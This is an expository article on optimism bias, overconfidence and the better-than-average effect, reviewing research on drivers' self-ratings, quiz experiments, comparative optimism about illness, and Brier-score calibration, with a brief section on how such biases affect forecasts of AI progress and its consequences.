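# Optimism bias and the above-average effect: does overconfidence drive progress or distort judgements of AI risk?

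## What optimism bias and overconfidence mean

Optimism bias is the tendency to expect better outcomes for oneself or one's plans than the evidence supports. Overconfidence is a broader term that psychologists have used for overestimating one's performance, ranking oneself too high among other people, and being too sure of one's beliefs. People have long disagreed about whether these errors do harm. Some argue that people would found fewer companies and finish fewer inventions if they saw their chances accurately. Others argue that the same errors lead to bad investments, late projects and avoidable dangers.

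Two of the best-known writers on optimism bias argue that it can both help and harm. Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist with a Nobel prize in economics, wrote in a condensed excerpt from *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) that for people who have to act, "optimism, even of the mildly delusional variety, may be a good thing". Confident founders find it easier to raise money and keep up their employees' morale, and optimists persist when they meet obstacles. In the same passage he warned that "risk-takers underestimate the odds they face", often while believing they are prudent. The neuroscientist Tali Sharot made a similar argument in *The optimism bias*, a 2012 TED talk. She said that to make progress, people have to imagine a different reality, and then "we need to believe that that reality is possible". Earlier in the talk, she had warned that "unrealistic optimism can lead to risky behavior,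 to financial collapse, to faulty planning".

Sharot would keep the optimism bias and add precautions. Her closing image is a penguin who believes it can fly and straps on a parachute. Kahneman, by contrast, said he would eliminate overconfidence when asked the title question of *What would I eliminate if I had a magic wand?* (Shariatmadari, 2015). Some of this disagreement may come from the two terms meaning different things. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Conversation With Daniel Kahneman*, he traced overconfidence to the difficulty of imagining alternatives to one's own way of thinking. Overconfidence in this sense is excessive certainty, and a person can be too certain of a pessimistic belief as easily as of an optimistic one.

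### Optimism bias and the better-than-average effect

Sharot's standard example of optimism bias is marriage. About 40% of marriages in the Western world end in divorce, but newlyweds put their own chance at zero. Some couples have good reason to think their chance is below 40%, but it cannot be zero for all of them.

That comparison is between a belief and what happens. Many studies instead test whether people think their own chance of a bad event is lower than the average person's, which is called comparative optimism. Jefferson, Bortolotti and Kuzmanovic (2017), in *What is unrealistic optimism?*, point out that the same person can be optimistic by one comparison and pessimistic by the other. For example, a woman may believe she is less likely than other women to get breast cancer and still put her own risk higher than a risk calculator would.

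Comparative optimism may not be an error, even when most people show it. If nine people each have a 1% risk of some misfortune and a tenth has a 91% risk, the average risk is 10%, and nine of the ten are right to say that theirs is below average. This is one reason to be careful with surveys in which people estimate their chances of illness and accident. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, found no optimism in five studies that controlled for statistical artefacts.

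The better-than-average effect is the finding that most people rate themselves above the average or the median. Surveys of drivers are the famous example. Jefferson and colleagues cite another, in which 94% of college professors said they did above-average work. The caution about averages applies here too, but no more than half of a group can be above the median.

Sharot has also defined "optimism bias" more loosely, in the newspaper article *Why humans look on the bright side* (2013), as a belief that things will probably go much better in future than they do now or did before. This is a poor definition for judging forecasts. A belief is biased only if it departs from the evidence, and this one may be correct. Somebody who predicted in 1950 that far fewer children would die in infancy by 2000 was optimistic in the ordinary sense and also right.

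### Three kinds of overconfidence

The most useful sorting of the subject comes from Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*. They found that researchers had routinely treated three different errors as if they had one cause:

- Overestimation is thinking that one's performance, speed or chance of success is higher than it is. Collins, in *Overconfidence*, gives the example of professional golfers, who believe they sink about 75% of their six-foot putts and in fact sink about 55%.
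- Overplacement is ranking oneself higher among others than one's true rank. A student who thinks her quiz score was the best in the class, when half the class beat her, has overplaced it.
- Overprecision is being too sure that one's belief is accurate. If people give a range that they are 90% sure contains the length of the Nile, the range typically contains it only about half the time.

Optimism about one's own plans is close to overestimation. It is not necessarily linked to overprecision, since a person can be far too sure that a project will fail.

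Moore and Healy's explanation of why overestimation and overplacement separate does not depend on vanity. People know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well, so they fall back on what they expected beforehand. Suppose a student expects everyone, herself included, to get 70% on an exam, and comes out feeling that she got 90%. The feeling could be wrong, as there may have been a trick question. A sensible estimate lies somewhere between the two:

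own estimate = w × 70 + (1 − w) × 90

Here w is the weight she puts on her earlier expectation, and it grows as she trusts the feeling less. With w at one half, she estimates her mark at 80. If her true mark was 90, she has underestimated herself by ten points. Doing well is partly a sign that the exam was easy and partly a sign that she had a good day, but only an easy exam would have helped the others too. So she raises her guess for them by less, perhaps to 75, and concludes that she beat them. If everyone got 90, she has both underestimated and overplaced herself. On a hard exam she makes the opposite errors, overestimating her mark and underplacing herself.

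To test this, Moore and Healy gave 82 people, recruited at Carnegie Mellon University, 18 ten-question trivia quizzes, of which six were easy, six medium and six hard. After each quiz, and before seeing the answers, the participants gave a probability for every possible score from 0 to 10, both for themselves and for a randomly chosen earlier participant. Accurate probabilities earned them more money.

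| Quiz | Average true score | Average estimate of own score | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | +0.79 | −1.36 |

The last column adjusts for any real difference between a participant's score and the other person's. On the hard quizzes, people overestimated their own scores but thought they had done worse than others. Across the 18 quizzes, the two errors had a correlation of −0.64. Within a single quiz, the correlation was weakly positive (0.29 on average), so differences in difficulty seem to explain the negative correlation across quizzes.

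Overprecision followed neither pattern. Participants were about 90% confident in ranges that contained the true score 73% of the time, and their confidence exceeded their accuracy at every level of difficulty. On the easy quizzes, they therefore underestimated their scores while being too sure of those estimates. Moore and Healy concede that their theory does little to explain overprecision. Trivia quizzes are also very different from wars and mergers, so the sizes of these errors should not be applied to other settings. The distinction between the three kinds of overconfidence does apply elsewhere, and one kind should not be inferred from another. Collins gives the example of a survey in which drivers rank themselves above average, which is no evidence that overconfidence led a chief executive into a disastrous merger.

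### Base rates, calibration and the Brier score

The simplest way to judge whether a forecast is biased is to compare it with the base rate, which is how often an event happens in the relevant population. If 40 marriages in 100 end in divorce, 40% is a reasonable starting estimate for a couple we know nothing else about.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. Judging calibration takes many forecasts. A single 90% forecast that fails proves very little, because about one in ten such forecasts should fail.

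The usual measure of accuracy comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to state anything other than what they believed. In the form now common, which *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, sets out, the score for one forecast is

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Take a forecast of 90%:

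- If the event happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01.
- If it does not, the score is (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81.

The penalty for a failed 90% forecast is 81 times the penalty for a successful one. A forecaster who says 90% ten times and is right nine times averages 0.09. One who says 90% ten times and is right seven times averages 0.25, the same as answering 50% to everything. Had the second forecaster said 70% each time, the average would have been 0.21. The extra 0.04 comes from overconfidence, since the forecaster's knowledge of the events is the same in both cases. Brier remarked that a forecaster "is fooling nobody but himself" if he puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify it.

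A forecaster can, however, get a low score without skill by repeating the base rate. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), a study of language models as forecasters, compares each score with the score from that strategy, as Brier did in 1950. In his example, it rained on three occasions out of ten. The ten forecasts scored 0.19, against 0.42 for saying 30% every time. (His original scale adds up the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2, double today's range.) The comparison matters most for rare events. If an accident happens in 2% of cases, a person who says 2% every time will average about 0.02 on the modern scale, which looks excellent but requires no ability to tell a dangerous case from a safe one.

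The score also doesn't show whether an error was optimistic or pessimistic. A 90% forecast of success that is followed by failure scores 0.81, as does a 90% forecast of failure that is followed by success. To distinguish optimism from general inaccuracy, one has to check whether the forecasts overestimated or underestimated the chance of success.

### What to ask of a supposed bias

Even an outcome clearly worse than predicted does not show whether optimism helped or hurt. Judging that requires knowing whether the belief was wrong, whether the wrong belief changed what people did, and who bore the consequences. People who argue about optimism and progress often answer one of these questions and assume the answers to the other two.

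The outcome is weaker evidence of whether a belief was wrong than it seems. A founder who was certain of success when the true chance was one in three was overconfident, even if she got lucky and succeeded. Jefferson and colleagues add that nobody can show that an individual is unrealistically optimistic without knowing that person's own risk, which is why most findings concern groups. A wrong belief may also be useful. Philosophers distinguish epistemic rationality, believing what one's evidence supports, from instrumental rationality, doing what serves one's ends. *Rational Optimism* (2024) draws on that distinction because optimism can be epistemically irrational and still bring practical benefits.

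It is harder to establish whether the belief changed anything, and the case for optimism seems weakest here. People may not mean what they tell researchers. The philosopher Owen Flanagan has argued that statements such as "I won't get divorced" express hopes. Jefferson and colleagues reply that people act on them, for instance by going without health insurance because they assume they will not fall seriously ill. That seems right, but people who act on an exaggerated belief might have done the same without the exaggeration. Suppose an inventor stakes $10,000 on a 10% chance of earning $500,000. The gamble is worth $50,000 on average, and someone who can afford to lose the stake might well take it knowing the true odds. An inventor who believes the chance is 60% is badly wrong but may make the same decision to start. The error might still matter later, by keeping the inventor at work after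 the evidence suggests the project will fail.

Sharot's own statement of the progress claim has this problem. Believing that a better reality is *possible* is not a bias, since many unlikely things are possible. Her argument supports ambition, but to show that optimism bias drives progress, she would need evidence that people who overrate their chances achieve more than equally ambitious people who do not.

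Overconfidence can affect both the people who misjudge a risk and others. Sharot quotes a California fire captain who wrote to her that investigations of firefighters' deaths often include the words "We didn't think the fire was going to do that". In those cases, the people who misjudged the danger were often among those who died. When a gain or loss falls on people who had no part in the judgement, economists call it a spillover. For example, a failed company may leave its competitors with a useful idea, or a mistaken safety judgement may injure neighbours. Kahneman hypothesises that the people with the most influence over others' lives are likely to be optimistic, overconfident and exposed to more risk than they realise. If he is right, spillovers are common where the bias is strongest.

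### Fast progress and good outcomes

In discussions of AI, "optimist" can mean someone who expects the technology to advance quickly or someone who expects the results to be good. The two meanings are easy to confuse, but a person who fears AI may also expect it to arrive soon.

People can be hopeful about one subject and gloomy about a related one. Sharot cites a 2007 survey for the BBC in which 93% of respondents were optimistic about the future of their own family and 17% were hopeful about other families. So there is no reason to expect a forecaster's errors about speed and about outcomes to be in the same direction.

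A forecaster might give a 10% chance that an AI system will be able to do a certain job within two years, and a 95% chance that companies will use such a system without serious harm. If the system arrives after one year and does serious harm in the next, the forecaster was too pessimistic about the technology and too optimistic about its consequences. The two forecasts' Brier scores are 0.81 and about 0.90, both very poor. A reader who assumed that AI forecasters are too optimistic and lowered both numbers would have improved the second forecast but made the first one worse.

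## Drivers who rate themselves above average

A small survey made drivers the standard example of the better-than-average effect. In *Are We All Less Risky and More Skillful Than Our Fellow Drivers?*, Svenson (1981) asked 80 people in Sweden and 81 in the United States to rank their driving against that of the other participants. Some ranked their safety and others their skill, choosing one of ten bands from the worst tenth of the group to the best. Most participants in both countries put themselves in the top half.

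In *We are all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers*, Koppel, Andersson and colleagues (2023) repeated the survey with 1,203 American drivers recruited online, and committed to their analysis in advance. Svenson's ten bands have no middle, so the researchers also tried one version with an eleventh option, "50% (average)", and another with a seven-point scale on which 4 meant average.

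| Sample and scale | Ranked themselves safer than the median | Ranked themselves more skilful than the median |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden, Svenson's survey | 77% | 69% |
| United States, Svenson's survey | 88% | 93% |
| United States, replication, ten bands | 93% | 91% |
| United States, replication, with a middle option | 91% | 78% |

On the seven-point scale, the average ratings were 5.5 for safety and 5.3 for skill. People chose the middle option most often when rating skill (15%), but even there more than three-quarters ranked themselves above the median.

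Svenson's participants compared themselves with one another, so some of them had to be wrong about their rank. In the replication, Koppel and colleagues asked participants to compare themselves with other drivers in their state. People who sign up for online surveys may drive better or worse than their neighbours, so their answers alone don't prove that any of them were wrong. Still, it is hard to believe that nine in ten of them are safer than the median driver. People clearly give these answers, but it is disputed whether the answers show an error in reasoning.

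### How large the effect is

Psychologists have asked similar questions about many other abilities and traits. Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues (2019), in *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation*, combined 124 published articles with 291 separate samples and 965,307 people, though five very large studies supplied 920,147 of those people. They found that people rate themselves 0.78 standard deviations above average, which is a large effect by the usual conventions. If the ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of that size means that about 78% of people rate themselves above the midpoint.

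The effect was larger for personality traits (0.89) than for abilities such as driving (0.51), and the figure for abilities is also less secure. Journals may be more likely to publish studies that find an effect, and Zell and colleagues included only published work. Most of their checks suggested that this had inflated the overall result very little. Under their harshest assumption about missing studies, a stress test that may be far too severe, the overall effect fell to 0.50 and the effect for abilities fell to 0.09, which is close to zero. The preregistered replication offers some reassurance about driving in particular.

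Most of the samples are Western. In 11 studies that put the same questions to Westerners and East Asians, the effect was 0.98 for Westerners and 0.40 for East Asians. In the three of those studies that separated traits by type, Westerners showed a much larger effect than East Asians on individualistic traits, such as independence (1.20 against 0.41), but there was no real difference on collectivistic traits, such as loyalty (0.96 against 1.03). One interpretation is that people everywhere think well of themselves on the traits their culture values.

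*In Search of East Asian Self-Enhancement* (Heine and Hamamura, 2007) rejects that interpretation. Heine and Hamamura pooled many different measures of whether people see themselves in a flattering light, and found an average effect of 0.87 for Westerners and −0.01 for East Asians. East Asians did favour themselves when they compared themselves with an average person, but Heine and Hamamura distrust that method. People tend to rate almost any individual above the average of that individual's group, and Zell and colleagues cite a study in which people did so even for strangers picked at random. If that is right, part of the better-than-average effect does not come from self-regard in any culture. Three studies of loyalty and independence are too few to settle the matter, but there is good reason not to assume that the Western figures apply to people in general.

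### Why the effect reverses on hard tasks

Vanity can't be the whole explanation, because people don't also think they are better than average at juggling. In a 1999 study, the psychologist Justin Kruger asked 37 Cornell students what percentage of their classmates they outperformed at each of eight activities. They put themselves above average at the four easier ones and below average at three of the four harder ones.

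Korbmacher, Kwan and Feldman (2022), in *Both better and worse than others depending on difficulty*, repeated the study online with 691 Americans. About a third got Kruger's wording, and the rest got either an easy or a hard version of each activity. For driving, the easy version was an automatic car in one's home country, and the hard version was a manual car in a country where people drive on the other side of the road. The table gives the average rank people claimed, where 50 is average.

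| Activity | Kruger's students | Replication, same wording | Easy version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using a mouse | 59 | 71 | 71 | 56 |
| Driving | 65 | 65 | 66 | 41 |
| Riding a bicycle | 64 | 61 | 66 | 49 |
| Saving money | 62 | 63 | 64 | 63 |
| Telling jokes | 47 | 52 | 60 | 41 |
| Playing chess | 28 | 41 | 48 | 42 |
| Juggling | 27 | 32 | 47 | 40 |
| Programming | 25 | 41 | 50 | 45 |

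Drivers rank themselves above average when they picture ordinary driving and below average when they picture something difficult. Zell and colleagues found the same reversal in seven studies that included both easy and hard abilities, with an effect of 1.10 for the easy ones and −0.52 for the hard ones.

One of Korbmacher and colleagues' analyses seems to count against this. After controlling for how people rated their own ability in absolute terms, the rated difficulty of an activity no longer predicted how they ranked themselves against others, at least in the group with Kruger's wording. This is probably less damaging than it sounds, because a hard task is supposed to lower people's rankings by lowering their opinion of their own ability. Holding that opinion fixed therefore removes most of the effect being tested.

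Kruger proposed that people judge their rank by thinking about themselves and largely forgetting everyone else. Someone who can't juggle ranks himself near the bottom, without considering that hardly anybody else can juggle either. The replication fits this explanation well. People's ratings of their own driving skill strongly predicted the rank they claimed (a standardised coefficient of 0.85, where 0 means no relationship), while their ratings of others' skill hardly mattered (−0.11).

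In Moore and Healy's account, which the exam example illustrated earlier, people do think about the others but know too little about them. Their model also shows what determines the size of the mistake. It treats a score on a quiz as the sum of two parts: S, the average score, which depends on how easy the quiz is for everybody, and L, the individual's own luck or skill. Suppose a woman learns that she scored x, and that before the quiz she expected the average to be m. Her best guess of somebody else's score is

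guess = β × m + (1 − β) × x

The weight β is the variance of L divided by the combined variance of L and S. In plain terms, it is large when people differ a lot from one another, and small when her main uncertainty was about the difficulty of the quiz. Suppose she expected an average of 5 out of 10 and β is one quarter:

- If she scores 9, she guesses that another person scored 8, and concludes that she did better.
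- If she scores 1, she guesses that the other person scored 2, and concludes that she did worse.

If everyone actually got the same score as she did, she is wrong both times. Moore and Healy don't claim that people do this arithmetic. Their predictions require only that people's guesses fall between what they expected and what they have since learned. They also cite an extreme case from another laboratory, in which students on average gave themselves a 6% chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on native Amazon plants.

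This account may also apply to driving, though less obviously, because most adults have driven for years. Drivers know their own records but very little about other people's. If they overestimate how common accidents are, they will take a clean record as evidence that they drive well. That is plausible, though neither Svenson nor Koppel and colleagues asked people how many accidents they expected others to have.

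### How accurate reasoning can produce a majority above the median

In Moore and Healy's account, people misjudge how easy the task is. In *Apparent Overconfidence*, Benoît and Dubra (2011) went further and showed that most people can rank themselves above the median even if everyone reasons perfectly and knows exactly how skill varies in the population.

A simple example shows how. Take 100 drivers, of whom half are skilled and half unskilled. Over some period, a skilled driver has a 10% chance of an accident and an unskilled driver has a 50% chance. All of them know these figures, but none of them knows which kind of driver he or she is. By the end of the period:

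- 45 of the skilled drivers have had no accident, and 5 have had one.
- 25 of the unskilled drivers have had no accident, and 25 have had one.

So 70 drivers have clean records, and 45 of them are skilled. A driver with a clean record who knows nothing else about her ability should therefore put her chance of being skilled at 45/70, or 64%. If a researcher asks drivers whether they are in the better half, 70% will sensibly say yes. Twenty-five of those 70 drivers will be wrong, but they can't know that from the evidence they have.

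The other 30 drivers should put their chance of being skilled at 5/30, or 17%. Across all 100 drivers, the average is (70 × 64% + 30 × 17%)/100, which is 50%, as it should be. A yes-or-no survey doesn't show this, because a driver who is 64% sure gives the same answer as one who is 99% sure.

Benoît and Dubra's 2007 draft, *Overconfidence?*, includes an example with three skill levels in which 60% of drivers rightly think they are more likely than not to be in the top third.

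There is a limit to how far this can go, which Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2013), in *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?*, state as a theorem. Suppose a share x of people each believe that they have at least a probability q of being in the top y of the population, where y is smaller than q. Accurate reasoners can produce this result if, and only if,

q × x ≤ y

If 80 out of 100 people each really had at least a 50% chance of being in the top 30, then on average at least 40 of them would be there, but there are only 30 places. At most 60 people could correctly believe they had such a chance. But nearly everybody can correctly believe that their chance of being in the top half is slightly better than even, so none of the percentages in the first table above can show that anybody reasoned badly.

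The detailed rankings are harder to explain without overconfidence. Half of Svenson's American participants who ranked their safety put themselves in the safest fifth. If each of them meant "I have at least a 50% chance of being there", at most 40% could rationally do so. In the replication with Svenson's ten bands, 71% put themselves in the safest 30%, where the limit is 60%. For skill, the share who put themselves in the top 30% was lower, at 61% with the ten bands and 52% when there was a middle option. Benoît and colleagues accept that Svenson's Americans would count as overconfident if they meant this, but call the assumption plausible but by no means certain.

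It is uncertain whether the 60% limit applies, because people may mean different things when they choose a band. Benoît and Dubra's draft gives the example of a woman estimating her reaction time. Her single most likely time puts her in the eighth band from the bottom, the middle of her range of guesses in the seventh, and her average guess in the sixth. All three answers are reasonable. The limit applies if people use the middle of their range, but not if they name the band that seems most likely.

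### Average accident rates and different ideas of good driving

Some surveys ask drivers to compare themselves with the average driver. As with the risk of illness, most people can then be right to say they are better than average. In *Can it be true that most drivers are safer than the average driver?*, Elvik (2013) points out that most drivers report no accidents over one to three years, and gives examples of data in which about 70% to 90% of drivers are safer than average.

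This does not apply to Svenson's question, which asked people for their position in a ranking, but it could apply to the seven-point scale in the replication, where people compared themselves with the average. On that scale, 81% rated themselves safer than average, which is within Elvik's range, so nearly all of those people may have been right.

People also disagree about what good driving is. One driver may be proud of keeping to the speed limit and another of quick reactions, and both may be right to rate themselves highly by their own standards. Svenson's wording probably added to the ambiguity, since the question about safety told people to compare their "skill" with other people's. Zell and colleagues report that the better-than-average effect is larger for vague qualities, and suggest that people choose definitions that suit them.

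This is probably not the main reason drivers rate themselves above average. People ranked themselves almost the same when Korbmacher and colleagues specified an automatic car in the driver's home country (66) as when they asked only about "driving" (65). However, the more specific question still didn't define driving well. A favourable definition can also lead to a real mistake. For example, a fast driver who equates safety with quick reactions could be right about their reactions but misjudge how likely they are to crash.

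### Experiments that could detect overplacement

Benoît and Dubra claimed that the usual surveys could not detect overplacement, not that people are free of it. With Moore, they then ran two experiments that could detect it, and published the results in 2015.

In the first experiment, 129 people looked at sample questions and then took an easy quiz of 20 logic and maths puzzles. The median score was 18. Before the quiz, they chose between betting on their own result and betting on drawing a chip of the right colour from a bag. They made several such choices, and the prize for each bet was $10.

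| Bet on oneself | Alternative | Share who bet on themselves | Most that accurate reasoning allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing in the top half | 50% chance of winning | 74% | 100% |
| Finishing in the top half | 60% chance of winning | 64% | 83% |
| Finishing in the top 30% | 50% chance of winning | 52% | 60% |

All three results are within the limits. The first would have been taken for overconfidence in much of the earlier literature. In the second, 22% of those who had bet on being in the top half switched to the bag when it offered a 60% chance, so some people held the belief only weakly.

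The actual scores allowed a stricter test. If the people who bet on finishing in the top 30% were right that they had at least an even chance, at least half of them should have succeeded, but only 33% did. Benoît and colleagues calculate that a gap this large would occur less than 1% of the time if people judged their chances accurately. Of those who had turned down the 60% chance, 55% finished in the top half, which is also slightly fewer than expected, but that could easily have been bad luck.

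In the second experiment, 74 students took a similar quiz and stated their probability of finishing in the top half, under rules that paid them most for an honest answer. If they had reasoned accurately, those probabilities should have averaged 50%, or just under 52% after rounding, but they averaged 67%. Students who had got all five practice questions right gave themselves a 71% chance on average, and 71% of them finished in the top half. The error came from students who had got three or four right. They gave themselves nearly the same chance, 68% or 69%, but only about 40% of them finished in the top half.

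This is much better evidence of overplacement than any survey of drivers, but it isn't conclusive. A 2009 version of the paper reported a single experiment, and the researchers could not reject the possibility that everybody had reasoned correctly. A person may also misjudge what a quiz measures without misjudging herself. And the students had little to lose by boasting, since a student who overstated her chances by 30 percentage points in the second experiment gave up less than 54 cents on average.

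People may like betting on themselves enough to accept slightly worse odds. Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli (2020), in *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters*, tested this by replacing the random draw with a bet on the participant's performance at a second task, so that people were betting on themselves whichever option they chose. Participants then put their chance of being in the top half at 54% on average, which is a small but statistically significant difference from 50%. Benoît and colleagues estimate that at least 68% of what the older method would have counted as overconfidence came from motives other than money.

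This weakens Zell and colleagues' argument that people's willingness to bet on being above average shows they sincerely believe it. Some of them may accept a small expected loss because they enjoy betting on themselves. People probably overplace themselves on easy tasks, but by much less than the surveys of drivers suggest.

### What a majority of drivers can prove

Suppose 80% of the drivers in a room say they are in the safer half. At least 30 in every 100 drivers must be wrong, because only 50 can be in that half. But their belief could still be reasonable, and we can't conclude that any particular driver is overconfident. To show that drivers as a group overestimate their rank, a researcher would have to ask each one for the probability that they are in the safer half and check whether the average is above 50%, or follow the drivers who claim a high rank and count their accidents. Svenson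 did neither, nor did Koppel and colleagues.

There is even less evidence on who gains or loses from the belief. Zell and colleagues found that people who rate themselves further above average tend to have higher self-esteem (a correlation of 0.34) and to be more satisfied with their lives (0.33). This is consistent with the belief benefiting the people who hold it, but contented people may just rate themselves higher. Benoît and Dubra note in a draft that if people overestimate their driving ability, telling them about the general risks will not make them careful enough. Some of the resulting harm would then fall on passengers and other road users.

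A high self-ranking is a poor guide to whether a driver takes too little care. Her care should depend on how likely she thinks a crash is, and her ranking of herself against other drivers does not determine that. She could place herself in the safest fifth and still overestimate her chance of an accident, and so might drive more carefully than she needs to.

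## People estimating their own chances of illness and misfortune

In *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, Weinstein (1980) asked 258 college students to compare their chances of 42 events with their classmates'. On average, the students showed comparative optimism, judging themselves more likely than others to experience good events, such as owning a home or living past 80, and less likely to experience bad ones, such as lung cancer or a heart attack before 40.

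Psychologists measure optimism bias in two ways, which Klein calls direct and indirect in *Optimistic Bias*, a guide for the US National Cancer Institute. In the direct method, people compare their own chances with those of the average person of their age and sex, often on a scale from −3 (much less likely) to +3 (much more likely). In the indirect method, people estimate their own chances and the average person's separately, and researchers subtract one from the other. Some studies find more optimism with the direct method and others with the indirect one.

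Both methods rely on the fact that the average of everybody's own risk must equal the average person's risk. If a whole group's answers average below zero, some of them must be wrong. Researchers can therefore detect the error without knowing anybody's true risk.

The basic result is easy to reproduce. According to *Why it won't happen to me*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, Chan and Feldman repeated another of Weinstein's studies in 2020 and found the same pattern, but weaker (0.40 standard deviations). *Comparative Optimism, Self-Superiority, Egocentric Impact Perception and Health Information Seeking*, a survey of more than 8,600 people about COVID-19, found effects of 0.80 for catching the disease and 0.35 for becoming severely ill. Researchers disagree about whether such answers show that people are too hopeful.

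### How accurate answers can look optimistic

Harris and Hahn (2011) argued in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* that three statistical artefacts could produce these results even if people had no bias.

Scale attenuation occurs when a response scale is too short. About 6% of people in the UK get lung cancer. Imagine a group of people who know their own futures. The 6% who will get the disease circle +3. The other 94% know that their risk is zero, which is a little below the average of 6%, so they circle −1. The group's average answer is

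0.06 × 3 + 0.94 × (−1) = −0.76

A researcher would mistake this for optimism, although everyone answered correctly. The answers would average zero only if the people who will get cancer chose a number nearly 16 times as far from zero as everyone else's, and the scale stops at 3. Real surveys probably have this problem too. Otten and van der Pligt found in 1996 that people seemed more optimistic on a scale from −4 to +4 than on one from −100 to +100.

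Minority undersampling occurs in small samples. A sample of 100 people should include six who will get lung cancer, but it is slightly more likely to include fewer than six (44%) than more than six (39%). If it includes five, the average in the example falls to −0.80. This artefact seems less important than scale attenuation. Samples with too many future patients are less common, but they differ from the expected number by more on average, so the errors cancel out when researchers average many studies.

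Base rate regression is harder to see. People tend to overestimate how common rare events are, because a guess about a small number has more room to be too high than too low. Suppose 10% of people will get a disease, but everybody believes the figure is 20%. Suppose also 80% of those who will get it have a family history, compared with 20% of those who won't.

- 26 people in every 100 have a family history. If they reason correctly from the figure of 20%, they put their own risk at 50%.
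- The other 74 put their own risk at about 6%.

These 100 estimates average about 17%. The same people would put the average person's risk at 20%, so they show comparative optimism. But their real average risk is 10%, so they are also too pessimistic. The indirect method does not prevent this false optimism, which appears when the researcher subtracts one estimate from the other.

### Rare good events

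All three artefacts depend on how rare an event is, so researchers can test for them. Optimistic people should expect more than their share of good events, however rare. If the artefacts explain the results, people should instead look pessimistic about rare good events, since most people won't experience them. Weinstein's list could not separate the two explanations very well, because many of its good events were fairly common and its bad ones were mostly rare.

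Kruger and Burrus, in *Egocentrism and Focalism in Unrealistic Optimism (and Pessimism)*, asked 50 students at the University of Illinois about 28 events, chosen so that the good and bad events had the same mix of common and rare ones. In direct comparisons, students thought they were more likely than average to experience common events (+0.45) and less likely to experience rare ones (−1.06), whether good or bad. Desirability had a much smaller effect.

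Kruger and Burrus think people make a real mistake here, but because they think mainly about themselves, as in Kruger's account of driving and juggling, and not because they are optimistic. In a second study, students compared themselves with the median student instead of the average one. For all 36 events, more students placed themselves on the side of the median that this explanation predicts than on the other side. As with drivers, though, a majority could reasonably hold such a belief if each of them was only slightly confident of it.

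Harris and colleagues ran a larger version of this test in the first of their five studies. They asked 102 women at Cardiff University about 40 events, using a scale from −5 to +5. The women then estimated how many of every 100 students like them would experience each event, and rated how desirable and controllable it was. The table gives some of the results.

| Event | Estimated number in 100 who will experience it | Own chance compared with average |
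|---|---|---|
| Owning a home | 72 | +1.28 |
| Liking one's job after university | 53 | +0.65 |
| Divorce within five years of marrying | 33 | −1.25 |
| Cancer of any kind | 32 | +0.34 |
| Injury in a road accident | 27 | +0.41 |
| Starting salary above £40,000 | 13 | −1.38 |
| Lung cancer | 13 | −1.21 |
| Marrying a millionaire | 4 | −1.52 |
| AIDS | 3 | −1.75 |

The women thought they were less likely than average to get lung cancer, as Weinstein would have predicted. But they were also pessimistic about getting a high starting salary, rating this as less likely for themselves than for the average person. Across all the events, they rated their chances below average for both bad events (−0.32) and good ones (−0.46). Their estimates of how common each event was explained 58% of the differences between events, and desirability explained nothing further. In a small follow-up, 84 women rated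 themselves more likely than average to experience seven common bad events.

Rarity isn't the whole explanation, because the women thought divorce and cancer were about equally common but expected to avoid only divorce. A likely reason is that people feel they have some control over their marriages. They could be right, since a woman who plans to marry carefully may well be at lower risk. But an overly optimistic woman would also expect to avoid divorce, and the ratings don't show whose risk is actually lower.

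Kruger and Burrus's results also include some evidence for optimism. With the indirect method, students rated their own chances of good events as higher than the average student's, even for rare events (+0.19), and their chances of bad events as lower, even for common events (−0.32). The artefacts would have made the number for rare good events negative. The sample was small, and students answered on a scale from 1 to 7, where "unlikely" may have meant "less likely than for other people". Still, the result for rare good events is hard to explain without some wishful thinking.

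### Experiments in which everyone has the same risk

Real illnesses are a poor test of optimism bias, because people know things about their health and habits that the researcher doesn't. So in their other four studies, Harris and colleagues gave everyone the same information and changed only who would suffer.

In one experiment, 95 students looked at a grid of hospital beds on which black squares marked the beds contaminated by an often fatal virus. Half estimated their own chance of getting a contaminated bed, and half estimated the chance for a student called Sarah. The estimates students gave for themselves were slightly higher than those for Sarah, which is the opposite of optimism, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

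In the next study, 389 Americans considered two imaginary situations. In one, a container of poison might fall where it would contaminate a city's drinking water. People thought an event more likely when its consequences were serious than when they were trivial. They did not think it less likely when it threatened them rather than someone else.

The last two studies used real money. A player drew four times from a bag of six counters, putting the counter back after each draw, and lost £5 if the single red counter came up at least once. The true chance of that is 52%. In the first version, with 200 people, the average estimate was 46% when the red counter cost somebody £5 and 37% when it cost nothing. People gave higher estimates when there was something to lose, and it made no difference whether they or another player would lose it. Both averages were still below the true chance, so a researcher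 who compared only the 46% with the truth would have found optimism. In the second version, people put the chance of losing higher for themselves than for others.

These are good experiments, but they test a narrow form of optimism. Nobody has a personal reason to expect better luck than Sarah in the allocation of hospital beds. Outside the laboratory, people have to find their own evidence, and a smoker may pay more attention to a grandfather who smoked until he was 95 than to the statistics. Harris and colleagues accept that people may look for information in a biased way, and limit their conclusion to how people use the information they have.

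### Comparing beliefs with real risks

In *Taking Stock of Unrealistic Optimism* (2013), Shepperd, Klein, Weinstein and colleagues replied to Harris and Hahn's original critique. They argued that the artefacts mainly affect studies that compare a group's own chances with the average, and that even there they are less of a problem than they seem. Harris and colleagues agree with the first point but not the second. They add that most research on optimism makes this comparison, so the critique still applies to most of the evidence.

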